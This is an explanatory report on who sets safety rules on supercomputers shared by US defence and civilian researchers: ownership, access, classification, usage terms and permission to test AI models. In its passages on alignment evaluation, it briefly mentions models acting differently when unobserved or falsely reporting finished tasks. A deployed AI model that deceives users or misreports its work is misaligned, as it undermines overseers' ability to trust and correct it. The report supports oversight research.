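# Who sets safety rules on compute clusters shared between armed forces and civilian researchers

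## What shared clusters are and what counts as a safety rule

A shared cluster is a large computer, or a linked group of computers, on which both defence users and civilian researchers run their work. Some of the world's fastest publicly funded machines are shared clusters. For decades they mostly ran simulations of the climate or nuclear explosions, and the important rules were about people and data. They now also train and run advanced AI models, so somebody has to decide how to guard these models, what users may do with them, and who may test them for dangerous behaviour.

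Several bodies make those decisions. The owner of a shared cluster holds legal title to it, the operator runs it day to day, and a sponsor vouches for a user or pays for a project. These are often separate organisations. Users get computing time through an allocation, a share that the owner or a committee grants to a project or institution.

### Why defence and civilian work share computers

Military and civilian researchers shared computers long before they used them for AI. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, trace the first supercomputers largely to defence money. Agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, supported early machines like the CDC 6600 and the ILLIAC IV, and the US national laboratories used them heavily. The Department of Energy's laboratories later ran work ranging from climate models to weapons simulations,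 which are both large physics calculations that suit much the same hardware.

Cost is the clearest reason to keep sharing clusters. The Department of Energy put the public and private investment in two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, at more than $1 billion (*Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers*, 2025). A government that bought separate machines of this kind for its armed forces and its universities would pay twice for the building, the power supply and the cooling.

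Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, according to the Centre for Future Generations in *Double-edged tech*, but several US universities have announced holdings of 100 to 300 Nvidia H100s. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that computing capacity was growing by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply capacity by a little over two at universities, six at the laboratories and eighteen in industry. Most of the stronger campus machines peak below 10 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), while Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has reached 1,353. An academic who needs that much computing power has few options outside government.

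The shortage of staff is harder to quantify. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, is designing two machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia. The machines' processors have to handle both conventional simulation and AI agents, and NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Few engineers can do such work, and separate military and civilian programmes would compete for them.

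Sharing a cluster has its own drawbacks. Davies and Vipra warn that large general-purpose machines can spread investment too thinly across different types of computing, and that such projects are hard to coordinate and specify. Users also have to follow one another's rules.

### Four arrangements

Governments divide these computers between defence and civilian users in four main ways:

- A defence-owned machine with civilian users. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) runs its own supercomputing centres and gives time on them to university scientists whose research it funds.
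- A civilian machine with defence users. The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin serves more than 6,000 clients, defence agencies among them, according to Yee, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, a CNN report.
- Paired open and secret machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California keeps El Capitan for secret weapons work and runs a smaller computer of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified research.
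- Company-owned computers on government land. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt AI data centre at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina.

Some machines do not fit a single category. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, started with civilian machines and is moving towards dual-use ones. Lux is harder to classify. The Department of Energy describes "co-investments" with private partners, with both sides sharing the computing power. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported instead that Oak Ridge hosts the machines and the companies pay for the hardware and software. The department's announcement does not name an owner. A company that has paid for a machine and has a claim to some of its computing time has an obvious argument for a say in its rules. Lux is already running, and *AMD grabs over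 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that it entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers at number 14 in November 2026. The terms at Savannah River are still open because NNSA has selected a negotiating partner but has not awarded a lease.

China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers with American processors and installed them in civilian national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. In February 2015 the US government put the university and all three centres on its Entity List, which names foreign bodies that need a licence to receive export-controlled American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) cites a belief that the machines served "nuclear explosive activities" but offers no evidence that an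 outsider could check. Tianhe-2's deputy chief designer, Yutong Lu, denied any military use in an interview with Scientific Computing World and described the work as basic science. The licence requirement applied to each centre as a whole, so it affected civilian projects as well as any military ones. The university kept buying under another name, according to the Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). China also turned to its own hardware, a policy that Dongarra, an American computer scientist who follows Chinese supercomputing, summed up as "Anything but from the US". By 2017 Tianhe-2 was getting a Chinese accelerator chip in an upgrade described by HPCwire (2017). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) later listed four more national centres. The export controls changed where the parts came from but did not let the US government decide who could use the machines.

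International law does not fill that gap. States have long controlled trade in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, through agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. But the Centre for Future Generations found that none of the widely accepted multilateral frameworks explicitly classes advanced AI, or the computing power behind it, as dual-use. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied the term to powerful AI models, but the EU's AI Act does not. The rules on a shared cluster therefore come mainly from national law, government departments and contracts.

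### Four kinds of rule

"Safety" on a shared cluster can refer to four different kinds of rule, and different bodies set them.

| Kind of rule | What it decides | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may log in, for which project, for how many hours | Legislature, owner, operator, sponsor |
| Secrecy and security | What is secret, who may see it, how to guard data and models | Legislature, owner, operator; the model supplier for its own model |
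| Permitted use | What people may do with the machine and the model | Legislature, owner, sponsor, model supplier |
| Testing of the model | Who may examine the model, how deeply, and who sees the results | Legislature, owner, sponsor, model supplier; an outside evaluator chooses its methods once it has access |

Access rules are the most familiar kind. Frontier is open to researchers from universities, industry and government, and scientific reviewers judge competing proposals for time on it. A defence body that owns a cluster can also require projects to be relevant to its mission, and a legislature can restrict access by foreign nationals.

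Classification is the legal marking of information as secret. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government's decision to trust that person with secrets up to a given level, made after a background investigation. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that whoever controls the information agrees that the person's work requires it. The information stays on a classified network, which has no connection to the internet.

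AI models add something new to guard, their weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model permanently. An operator can let people query a model without giving them access to its weights, and this is enough for most users. Some kinds of safety research need more access because they look for signs of deception in the model's internal workings as well as in its answers.

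Security failures on a shared machine can affect military and civilian users together. In November 2026 the Japanese research institute Riken shut down its supercomputer Fugaku after finding unauthorised access. According to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026), the machine supports scientific research and the development of industrial and military technologies. The intruders may have taken the personal data of more than 4,000 users, as Haslam reported in *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (2026). The alleged theft from the Tianjin centre is far larger. A hacker offered to sell a dataset that supposedly holds more than 10 petabytes, including classified defence documents and missile schematics. If the data is genuine, a centre with thousands of outside clients also held weapons secrets. Owners therefore have good reason to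 be strict about who gets in and what software they bring, and safety researchers will face the same restrictions.

Rules on permitted use govern what people may do once they have access. A legislature can forbid a use, and an owner can reserve a machine for certain missions. Suppliers of commercial AI models also attach usage terms, which are conditions on what customers may do with the models. OpenAI's models on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, involve an outside supplier of this kind, whereas physics codes written inside a weapons laboratory did not. A supplier may be unable to enforce its terms if its staff cannot see the network.

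The last kind of rule concerns tests of the model itself, which are of two easily confused types. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model pursues the aims its developers and users intend, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The two can give different results, since a very capable model may be honest while a weaker one may report finishing a task it never did.

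Alignment is usually harder to test than capability. An evaluator can check whether a model can write an exploit by asking for one and seeing if it works. But a model that behaves well in an obvious test may still behave badly in ordinary use, so an alignment evaluator needs conditions close to the real ones, with the same instructions, tools and sort of user. On a classified network, those conditions are secret. The Centre for Future Generations noted in its brief, which predates the current generation of models, that evaluations often stop once a model is in service and that existing tests can miss abilities that emerge later.

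An outside evaluator may be a university group or a government body, such as CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Even if it designs an excellent test, it has no right to run it unless that right comes from a law or from the parties who control the machine and the model.

These kinds of rule can also conflict. A model on a sealed network, where every user has a clearance and every use is lawful, could still mislead its users. Probably only a test would reveal this, and the rules that seal the network make testing harder to arrange.

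### One request and the permissions it needs

Imagine a university researcher who asks to test whether a model installed on a shared cluster deceives its users, and to publish the result. In the most demanding case a company supplies the model and it runs on a classified network. The researcher would then need:

1. A sponsor with standing on the machine, willing to vouch for the project.
2. An account from the operator, who will check the researcher's identity and often nationality.
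3. An allocation of computing time from the owner or its committee. Deception may be rare, so the test needs a great many conversations, and a small allocation could miss it.
4. A security clearance from the government.
5. A need-to-know decision from the office that controls the model's use. That office may not accept curiosity about the model's honesty as a need.
6. The supplier's consent. Its usage terms may forbid attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which is exactly what a deception test has to attempt.
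7. Access deep enough for the question, perhaps including the model's hidden instructions, internal workings or weights. The supplier and the operator would both have to agree.
8. Leave from the agency whose staff use the model to study their real conversations with it, and approval from the university's ethics board if those staff take part.
9. A security officer's approval to bring test software onto the network and to carry results off it.
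10. Clearance to publish, from officials who check the paper for secrets and from any supplier or sponsor with a contractual right to review it.

The tenth permission comes after the work is finished, so a researcher could spend years on the test and produce a finding that only cleared readers may see. Several of the other permissions affect independence. Independent safety research here means the study of a model's risks by people whom neither its developer nor its military user employs or can silence. If the military user is also the sponsor, it can withdraw its support halfway through, and a supplier with a right of review can delay the paper.

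Most of this does not apply when the machine is unclassified and anyone may download the model's weights. The researcher would still need a sponsor, an account and an allocation, would have to respect the model's licence, and might face a light review before publication. The researcher could also avoid the cluster by testing the supplier's public version of the model from a campus computer. But the copy on the cluster may have had further training and may work with different instructions and tools, so finding no deception in the public version would not settle whether the cluster's copy deceives its users.

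## Paired open and secret machines at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, with main sites in both states. Weapons scientists there have worked with university researchers on government supercomputers since the 1990s. The usual way to keep secrets is to buy two machines, a large one for classified work and a smaller one that people without clearances can use.

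### Who owns and runs the laboratories

The federal government owns all three laboratory sites, and NNSA pays a company to run each one and employ its staff. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia.

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order on foreign scientists' access to unclassified work, applies directly to federal staff. For the companies that run the laboratories, a contracting officer has to write an attachment to the order into each contract, and the company must pass the same terms on to its subcontractors. If the department cancels the order, the old terms stay in force until someone changes the contract. The head of NNSA can also set separate policies for the weapons laboratories unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them. A department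 rule on testing AI models would presumably reach Los Alamos through the same slow process.

One NNSA programme, Advanced Simulation and Computing, pays for the largest machines. NNSA's *Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program IV* (2024), a call for university proposals, explains how the programme began. The United States has observed a moratorium on underground nuclear tests since 1992, so the laboratories must judge the condition of old weapons from experiments and simulations. The Department of Energy began the programme in 1995 and brought in universities two years later, because it needed better simulation methods than the laboratories could develop alone.

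### El Capitan and Tuolumne

El Capitan, the secret machine at Livermore, has a peak speed of 2,790 petaflops. That is more than 22 times the speed of Sierra, the laboratory's previous flagship, according to Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan*. Tuolumne, its open sibling, stands next to it and uses the same type of AMD processor. Fahey and Sena (2025) told university users in *Computer Resource Team (CRT)* that Tuolumne's peak is 288.9 petaflops, about a tenth of El Capitan's. When installation of El Capitan began, Livermore's target for Tuolumne was 10% to 15% of El Capitan's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*. Sierra also had a smaller open companion, the 23-petaflop Lassen, which Livermore scheduled for retirement in September 2025.

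Since the two machines share a design, a programmer can develop a code on Tuolumne and expect it to run on El Capitan, but the rules for getting an account are very different. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) puts Tuolumne in its Open Computing Facility. Under LLNL's instructions for new users, an applicant takes an online course and obtains an official Livermore user name. Researchers from partner universities and the other two laboratories apply through a shared portal, while any other outside collaborator needs a host at Livermore to make the request. Non-US citizens can get accounts after extra vetting.

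El Capitan belongs to the Secure Computing Facility. Whatever their project, users must have a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's clearance for people who work with nuclear weapons information, to request an account there. New users set up their first password in person or receive it by US mail.

The laboratories also restrict access to some of their unclassified machines. Livermore divides its unclassified machines into a collaboration zone, which outside partners use, and a restricted zone, where users need special approval and a second login through a gateway computer. In 2020 Sandia offered universities time on two of its larger clusters, Eclipse and Attaway, but only to US citizens, because both were on a restricted network. *Overview of the Computer Resource Team (CRT)* (Fahey, Santos and Uphoff, 2020) listed no such condition for Solo, a cluster with about a quarter as many nodes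 (individual computers).

### The months before a machine goes secret

A new flagship supercomputer usually starts on unclassified work, as Sequoia, an earlier Livermore machine, did. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* reports that researchers ran a record simulation on all 1,572,864 of its processor cores before NNSA announced its move to classified work.

El Capitan was also used for open work before it moved to classified work. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) dates the first deliveries to March 2024 and the laboratory's formal acceptance to October. The first users worked on the collaboration network, and the machine moved to the classified side in March 2025. Its open period therefore lasted less than a year, with only about five months after acceptance.

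The term "open science" only loosely describes much of the work done in those months. NNSA's milestone required at least three unclassified applications from its own simulation programme, and the three runs that LeGendre and Bertsch highlight all used the programme's codes. One code, Ares, simulated two fluids mixing as they are squeezed inwards, on a grid of 97.5 billion cells. It ran four times as fast as on Sierra, with half as many nodes. Another, Miranda, ran a high-resolution wind tunnel simulation on 4,096 nodes. The acceptance tests did include civilian science, such as cosmology and a model of the Earth's climate system, but their purpose was to measure the machine's performance. The open period also helps the owner, since suppliers' engineers can presumably fix early faults without security clearances.

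When the machine moves, civilian users lose their accounts unless they hold a Q clearance. They can also lose files. At a user meeting four days before the move, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025), in *El Capitan Systems*, warned that the main file system would start clean with "no data preserved", so anyone who wanted to keep results had to copy them elsewhere. The greatest scientific loss is scale. Tuolumne, the open machine, has 1,152 nodes, so neither the Ares run, which used 2,048, nor the Miranda run would fit on it. Other scientists who read a paper based on such a run cannot repeat the calculation there at full size.

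Unclassified users also faced a gap in service when El Capitan moved to classified work, because Tuolumne was still in "early access". Tuolumne's ordinary limit was 256 nodes for 12 hours, though users could ask the help desk for more.

Cleared scientists also had to wait, because Livermore planned to test and adapt codes after the move and start regular weapons work only in September 2025.

### Mission and Vision

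Los Alamos is preparing its own pair, Mission and Vision. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space" once it is operational and will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current machine for national security simulations. That wording suggests Mission is unlikely to have a long open period like El Capitan's. Vision will take unclassified work in fields such as materials science, energy and biomedicine.

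Mission and Vision may be more equal than the pair at Livermore, because Los Alamos expects their AI capabilities to be similar. But Vision's intended users are mostly from the laboratory itself. The announcement links Vision to Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a fund for projects that the laboratory chooses itself, and does not mention university centres. An outside academic would probably need a partner at Los Alamos. A third machine, Veritas, will serve the same fund, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

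The schedule has slipped. In 2025 Los Alamos expected both machines to be operating in 2027, but it now gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment without assigning a year to each. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) puts Mission, the secret machine, in 2027 and Vision, the open one, in 2028. If that is right, cleared users will have the new hardware about a year before anyone else. Los Alamos also expected Starlight, the first part of Mission, before the end of 2026. All these dates depend on Congress providing the money.

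### What universities get, and on what terms

NNSA's main link with universities is the Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program, which grew out of the 1997 scheme. NNSA chose nine universities for the current round, which ends in 2030 (NNSA, 2025). Florida, MIT, Michigan, Oregon State and Virginia run large centres, with up to $17.5 million each over five years. Brown, Michigan State, New Mexico and the University of California at San Diego run smaller ones, with up to $5 million each. All nine can use unclassified NNSA machines.

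The university centres' guaranteed share is small. The allocations that Fahey and Sena list for the 2026 financial year add up to about 6.5% of Tuolumne and 16.6% of Dane, a much slower conventional cluster. Those totals include six universities from the previous round, whose time was due to end in December 2025 unless NNSA extended it. The nine current centres alone have about 5% of Tuolumne, or roughly 0.5% of the combined peak speed of Tuolumne and El Capitan.

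Universities' percentages were higher in 2020, when they had 10% of Lassen. But Tuolumne is over twelve times as fast, so 5% of it provides about six times as much computing as 10% of Lassen did. Universities can also use idle time beyond their allocation, and in June 2025 they used 126% of their allocation on Dane. For AI research, the size of a single job may matter more than the monthly average. A 256-node job on Tuolumne can use 1,024 AI-capable processors, several times what many universities own.

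As the sponsor, NNSA requires all work to be unclassified and to suit the weapons programme. The 2024 call welcomed research on turbulence, hypersonic flight, plasma and damaged materials, and ruled out climate, infectious disease and economics as main subjects. It also invited work on AI, including attacks on machine-learning systems and "the credibility and trustworthiness of AI/ML". In context, trustworthiness mostly means that a model predicts a physical system accurately and gives reliable error estimates. A university might stretch that to cover a study of whether a language model deceives its users, but NNSA would decide whether the study belonged in the programme.

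The terms also tie the universities closely to the laboratories. Every graduate student the programme funds must spend ten consecutive weeks at one of the three laboratories, and most research staff must spend a week there each year. Laboratory scientists review each centre annually, and NNSA can have a laboratory test a centre's results independently. This arrangement brings NNSA recruits and gives students experience and contacts they could hardly find elsewhere. It is less helpful for independent safety research, because a centre that criticised an NNSA model would be criticising its funder, its computer supplier and a likely employer of its students.

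University teams can plan to publish work done on Tuolumne because the whole project is unclassified from the start. They cannot take this for granted on El Capitan, the secret machine. Even on Tuolumne, export-control law applies to some unclassified subjects, and a paper with a laboratory co-author would probably need that laboratory's approval too.

### Foreign researchers

Congress set the strictest rule on nationality. Since April 2025, *10 U.S.C. § 6222* has required the Department of Energy to keep citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran out of the non-public parts of weapons laboratory facilities that support NNSA's mission. The statute exempts permanent residents of the United States. To waive the ban for one person, the Secretary of Energy must certify to Congress, at least 30 days before admission, that admitting the person serves national security and will reveal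 no classified data.

The department's 2026 order repeats the ban but leaves out the exemption for permanent residents, so as worded it is stricter than the law. Neither text makes clear whether the ban applies to a Chinese student who never visits Livermore but logs in to Tuolumne from a campus in Michigan. The law concerns admission to a place, while the order defines an access request to include remote use of the department's technology.

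The same student would face the internship rule anyway. NNSA requires every student it funds to complete a ten-week internship, and a citizen of one of the four countries without permanent residence would apparently need a waiver certified to Congress to do so. A law about visitors to weapons sites can therefore limit who joins an unclassified university project.

Other foreign researchers can take part with permission. NNSA requires the professors who lead a centre to be "U.S. persons", which broadly means citizens and permanent residents, and it must approve each foreign student or staff member. Under the department's order, a US citizen must make every decision on access, normally the head of the site's federal field office, or the laboratory director if the field office has delegated the power. Approval lasts up to two years for people from countries on the department's sensitive list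 and up to four for most others. In 2020 Fahey and colleagues told universities to allow 30 to 90 days for a non-citizen's account and one or two weeks for a citizen's.

The order makes exceptions for open science. It exempts requests for non-sensitive information that is already public or that researchers have documented plans to publish. It also exempts researchers at the department's civilian user facilities from one of the reviews, a check against a list of emerging technologies that the department wants to protect. This second exemption does not cover users of a weapons laboratory's open machine.

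### Who sets which rule

| Rule | Who sets it | Who applies it or can allow an exception |
|---|---|---|
| No citizens of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in non-public areas | Congress | Secretary of Energy or head of NNSA, through a waiver certified to Congress |
| Approval of other foreign users | Congress and the Department of Energy | Federal field office, or the laboratory director by delegation |
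| Q clearance for El Capitan | Department of Energy | Livermore's account office |
| Move of a new machine to the secret network | NNSA's computing programme | The host laboratory |
| Process for granting time on El Capitan | NNSA's computing programme, with the laboratories | The programme's computing campaigns |
| Size and length of jobs on Tuolumne | Livermore | Livermore's support staff |
| Subjects and membership of university centres | NNSA, as sponsor | NNSA's project and grants officers |

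Congress and the department mainly decide who may enter. NNSA decides what the machines are for, and the laboratories run them day to day, with some freedom of their own. Livermore's director, for instance, pays for extra computers so that every programme at the laboratory gets some time, as LLNL's *Allocations* explains. None of the rules in the table covers who may or must test an AI model for deception.

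### What the open machine can and cannot offer

Pairing works well for ordinary science. Uncleared researchers get one of the world's faster computers without having to pass every result through a secrecy review, and the weapons programme gets codes that outsiders have helped to improve. A single machine that switched between secret and open work would be much harder to manage, because staff would have to clear its storage at every switch.

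Pairing open and secret machines works less well for AI safety research. A university team with a suitable project could load a freely available model onto Tuolumne, examine its internal workings and publish the findings. But those findings might not hold for a copy that Livermore staff had trained further on weapons data and installed on El Capitan, and only people with security clearances could test that copy.

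Software and data can move from the open side to the secret side, which offers a partial way round this. Livermore has a transfer service for one of its secret networks. A university group could write a deception test on Tuolumne and hand it to cleared staff to run, much as cleared colleagues already review one another's work on weapons safety. The group would have to rely on those staff to run the test properly, and on security officers to release enough of the results to be useful. Researchers often find out what a model is doing by following up odd answers, and the group could not do that itself.

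Open machines also may not stay open. Los Alamos moved Venado, whose success Vision is meant to build on, to its classified network, where it now runs OpenAI's models.

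## The Pentagon's own supercomputers and their civilian users

Most of the Pentagon's own supercomputers belong to the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP), which Congress established in 1992. Military scientists and engineers use the machines to design ships and aircraft, forecast weather and ocean conditions, and simulate tests that would be too costly or dangerous to carry out.

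### Five centres and a fixed split of time

The US Army Engineer Research and Development Center in Vicksburg, Mississippi, manages HPCMP for the whole Pentagon. The Army took the programme over in the 2012 financial year, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012). The programme's five computing centres are in Vicksburg, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and on the Hawaiian island of Maui. Individual services run centres day to day; the Navy's weather and oceanography command, for example, runs the one at Stennis.

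According to Slonaker's *DoD High Performance Computing Modernization Program Update* (2024), the Army, Navy and Air Force each get 30% of the computing time, and other defence agencies get 10%. Users pay nothing for their hours. About 100 officials, called Service/Agency Approval Authorities, divide these shares among projects and can trade hours with one another. They must also ensure that the work supports the department. Universities have no share of their own, so their scientists use the share of whichever service or agency sponsors them.

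Projects that need much more computing time can compete for "Frontier" status, which is unrelated to Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. On one of the Navy centre's computers, a Frontier job can use up to 98,304 processor cores, twice the standard limit.

HPCMP's machines are small compared with those at the weapons laboratories. The 14 on Slonaker's list, some of them not yet in service, had a combined peak of about 135 petaflops, less than half that of Tuolumne, Livermore's open machine. Most are built for conventional simulation, and HPCMP has aimed to equip only about 15% of each new system for AI. The two machines that HPCMP's *Centers News* announced for Wright-Patterson in 2026 have 64 Nvidia H100s between them, fewer than several universities own. In late 2024, a machine-learning job on Narwhal, one of the Navy's largest computers, could use a single node with at most two older Nvidia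 chips for 24 hours, according to HPCMP's *Unclassified Systems*. That is enough to study a small language model but not to train an advanced one.

Much larger military AI machines may follow. The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing and secure computing infrastructure for fiscal year 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*.

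### How a university researcher gets an account

According to its site guide, the Navy DSRC, the programme's centre at Stennis, gives accounts only to the Pentagon's own researchers and engineers, its contractors, and university staff working on one of its research grants. The Pentagon therefore first controls what civilians can study when it chooses which grants to fund. A university researcher who wanted to test AI models for deception would have to persuade a military research office to fund the project before applying for an account.

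After receiving a grant, the researcher contacts an approval authority and registers online. HPCMP's *Getting Started* asks applicants for their citizenship and, if they do not work for the government, the name of a contact who does. They must also sign a user agreement and complete a yearly course in computer security.

Every user, even one who will only use unclassified machines, must have either a security clearance or a National Agency Check with Inquiries, a basic federal background check. The researcher's security officer sends the details to Vicksburg in a "visit request", although nobody has to travel. The request is valid for up to a year.

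The approval authority then accepts or rejects the application. A rejected applicant can discuss the decision with that official or an alternate and apply again, but the instructions include no appeal to anyone else. Successful applicants without a military identity card receive a hardware key for logging in and have to arrange access to each computer separately.

HPCMP's citizenship rules differ from those at the weapons laboratories. Its *Visit Request* bars citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. China and Russia are not on the list, so a Chinese doctoral student in the United States is not automatically excluded, but would still need the background check and the approval authority's agreement. HPCMP also has a government endorsement form for non-US citizens.

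A foreign agency can send the visit request only if the two governments already have an agreement. The Army's security office checks with the user's government contact and limits the user to unclassified machines, whatever clearance they hold at home. Users who want to log in while traveling abroad need permission at least five working days in advance, and HPCMP immediately deactivates the accounts of those who try without it.

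An account does not guarantee much computing time. The approval authority normally grants a project hours from the sponsoring service's share. In the 2023 financial year, however, HPCMP's own resource management office allocated time on two AI machines, and researchers had to send their requests through their approval authorities. A project with no allocation on a machine may still be able to run jobs there at the lowest priority. On the Navy's computers, these jobs can run for up to four hours at a time.

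The rules on publication are less clear. Slonaker's slides are marked as approved for public release, but HPCMP's account instructions and the Navy centre's policies do not describe any review of users' papers. For a university scientist, the grant or the sponsoring office would probably set any such requirement, so two people using the same computer could face different limits on what they publish.

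These arrangements give the approval authority a lot of power over a project. The same official admits the researcher, grants the hours and checks that the work serves the military. If the researcher breaks the rule against sharing an account, the approval authority decides whether to return the files, transfer them to someone else or have them deleted. A researcher who lost eligibility would lose access at once but would normally have a year to retrieve any data. These powers are reasonable for a military research programme, but they would leave safety researchers as dependent on their sponsor as NNSA's university centres are.

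### Shared machines for work above secret

The Air Force's centre at Wright-Patterson also has a facility for work classified above secret, including top-secret work. It began with a 2016 HPCMP study of demand for shared computers at that level. The study recommended three above-secret machines and a large unclassified one of the same design, so that programmers could test software on the unclassified machine first. Route Fifty's *AF Research Lab launches shared classified supercomputing* reported in 2019 that three computers, Voodoo, Shadow and Spectre, would do classified work in a new secure extension. A fourth, the $15 million Mustang, would start in a separate unclassified wing.

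The idea resembles the pairing of El Capitan and Tuolumne, but Air Force officials planned to raise Mustang's classification as projects matured, so unclassified users could expect to lose access eventually. Mustang was not on Slonaker's list in 2024, but it is unclear from the list whether the Air Force had retired it or moved it to restricted work.

Jeff Graham, the centre's director, argued that sharing would save the Pentagon billions of dollars because secret programmes would no longer each have to build a secure room and buy a small computer. That total is hard to check, but the reasoning is sound. Sharing could also help with AI testing, because a cleared evaluator from another federal agency could use the existing machines instead of waiting for a new secure facility, subject to the usual need-to-know decision.

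University researchers have much more limited access to this facility than to the unclassified machines. Route Fifty describes it as open to researchers across the Pentagon and other federal agencies and does not mention universities. An academic would need at least the right clearance and a project that required secret work.

Outsiders can also see less of how the classified machines are run. For its unclassified computers, HPCMP publishes a live table showing which centres follow each of its common policies. The *Charter* for those policies provides for a yearly audit for classified computers, but no such table.

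### The Naval Postgraduate School's AI supercomputer

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, is a military university whose students include officers from several services. In July 2026 it launched an Nvidia DGX GB300, an AI supercomputer with 72 graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training and running AI models. *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (Seck, 2026) calls it the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer. That presumably refers to AI calculations, since HPCMP's machines have many more conventional processors.

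Nvidia supplied the computer under a cooperative research and development agreement dating from December 2024. Such agreements let a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results. *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the machine as a donation. The company gains future commanders who have trained on its products. According to GovCIO Media's *NPS Launches First New NVIDIA AI Supercomputer in US Military*, Michael Owen, who leads the school's AI task force, said the partnership also provides teaching kits for courses. Neither the press reports nor the school's computing page explains whether Nvidia has any say in how the school uses the machine.

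The GB300 is open to academic work mainly because it belongs to a university, the Naval Postgraduate School. It sits on the school's own network, and *Research Computing (AI-HPC)*, the school's page on the system, describes it as an on-campus platform for researchers. Planned subjects include weather, oceanography, cybersecurity and disaster response. The school can exchange large datasets with other universities, but the page lists no way for their staff to apply for time on the GB300, so an outsider would probably need a faculty partner.

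For people with access, the machine is much better suited to AI safety research than most of HPCMP's computers. The school lists large-scale training among the machine's uses, and 72 recent processors are enough to run and modify many openly available models. Owen said that future leaders need to understand AI well enough to judge its limits and use it ethically. A faculty member could reasonably argue that a study of deceptive models fits that aim. But the school's page has no rules on which models people may train or who may test them.

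### Published rules cover users and data

HPCMP's public documents contain no rule specifically on AI models. These documents include the account instructions, the rules for foreign users, the Navy centre's eleven policies and HPCMP's *Compliance Matrix*, an index of 39 common policies. The index covers topics such as text editors, queue names and file storage, and its newest policy numbers date from the 2020 financial year. None of these documents mentions training runs, autonomous agents, hazardous capabilities or tests of a model's behaviour. A web search found such rules only at civilian centres.

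HPCMP may have stricter rules that outsiders cannot read. Its main use policy for unclassified machines is behind a military login, as are the Navy centre's pages on restricted systems. A university researcher might therefore learn of a restriction on AI only after winning a grant and passing the background check.

Some general rules affect AI. Users of the Navy centre need permission to run software that communicates with a remote computer, so an AI agent that sends requests to a commercial model over the internet would need approval. Users are also responsible for keeping malicious software off the system, which could complicate a test of whether a model can write an attack program. No public rule settles whether a project may train a model with dangerous abilities, so the approval authority would presumably have to decide whether the work supported the department.

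HPCMP could use two existing bodies to write an AI policy. Its Baseline Configuration Team sets common rules for its centres, and its User Advocacy Group lets researchers press for changes.

### What civilian centres have written about AI agents

Some civilian centres have already written such rules. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* encourages researchers to train and run models on its shared computers, but restricts software that can act on the machine for a user. It bans any workflow in which an AI agent keeps taking actions without a person approving each one, such as repeatedly running a program and revising it based on the results. Written instructions on how the agent should behave do not count as human oversight. Users are responsible for everything an agent does under their accounts, and staff can stop a suspicious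 job before they know what the user intended.

The policy is meant to protect the computers and other people's data. It does not limit a model's dangerous knowledge or require anyone to test the model's honesty, and it could make some alignment evaluations harder. A researcher could still question a model in conversation, but could not let an agent operate the cluster to see how it behaves over hundreds of unsupervised steps.

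NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre, allows coding agents more autonomy. Users can let an agent work without approval prompts inside a container (a sealed software environment) if it has no network connection and cannot change outside files. That would suit many alignment tests better than Arizona's ban. But NERSC forbids agents from doing security testing, which could rule out some evaluations of a model's hacking ability.

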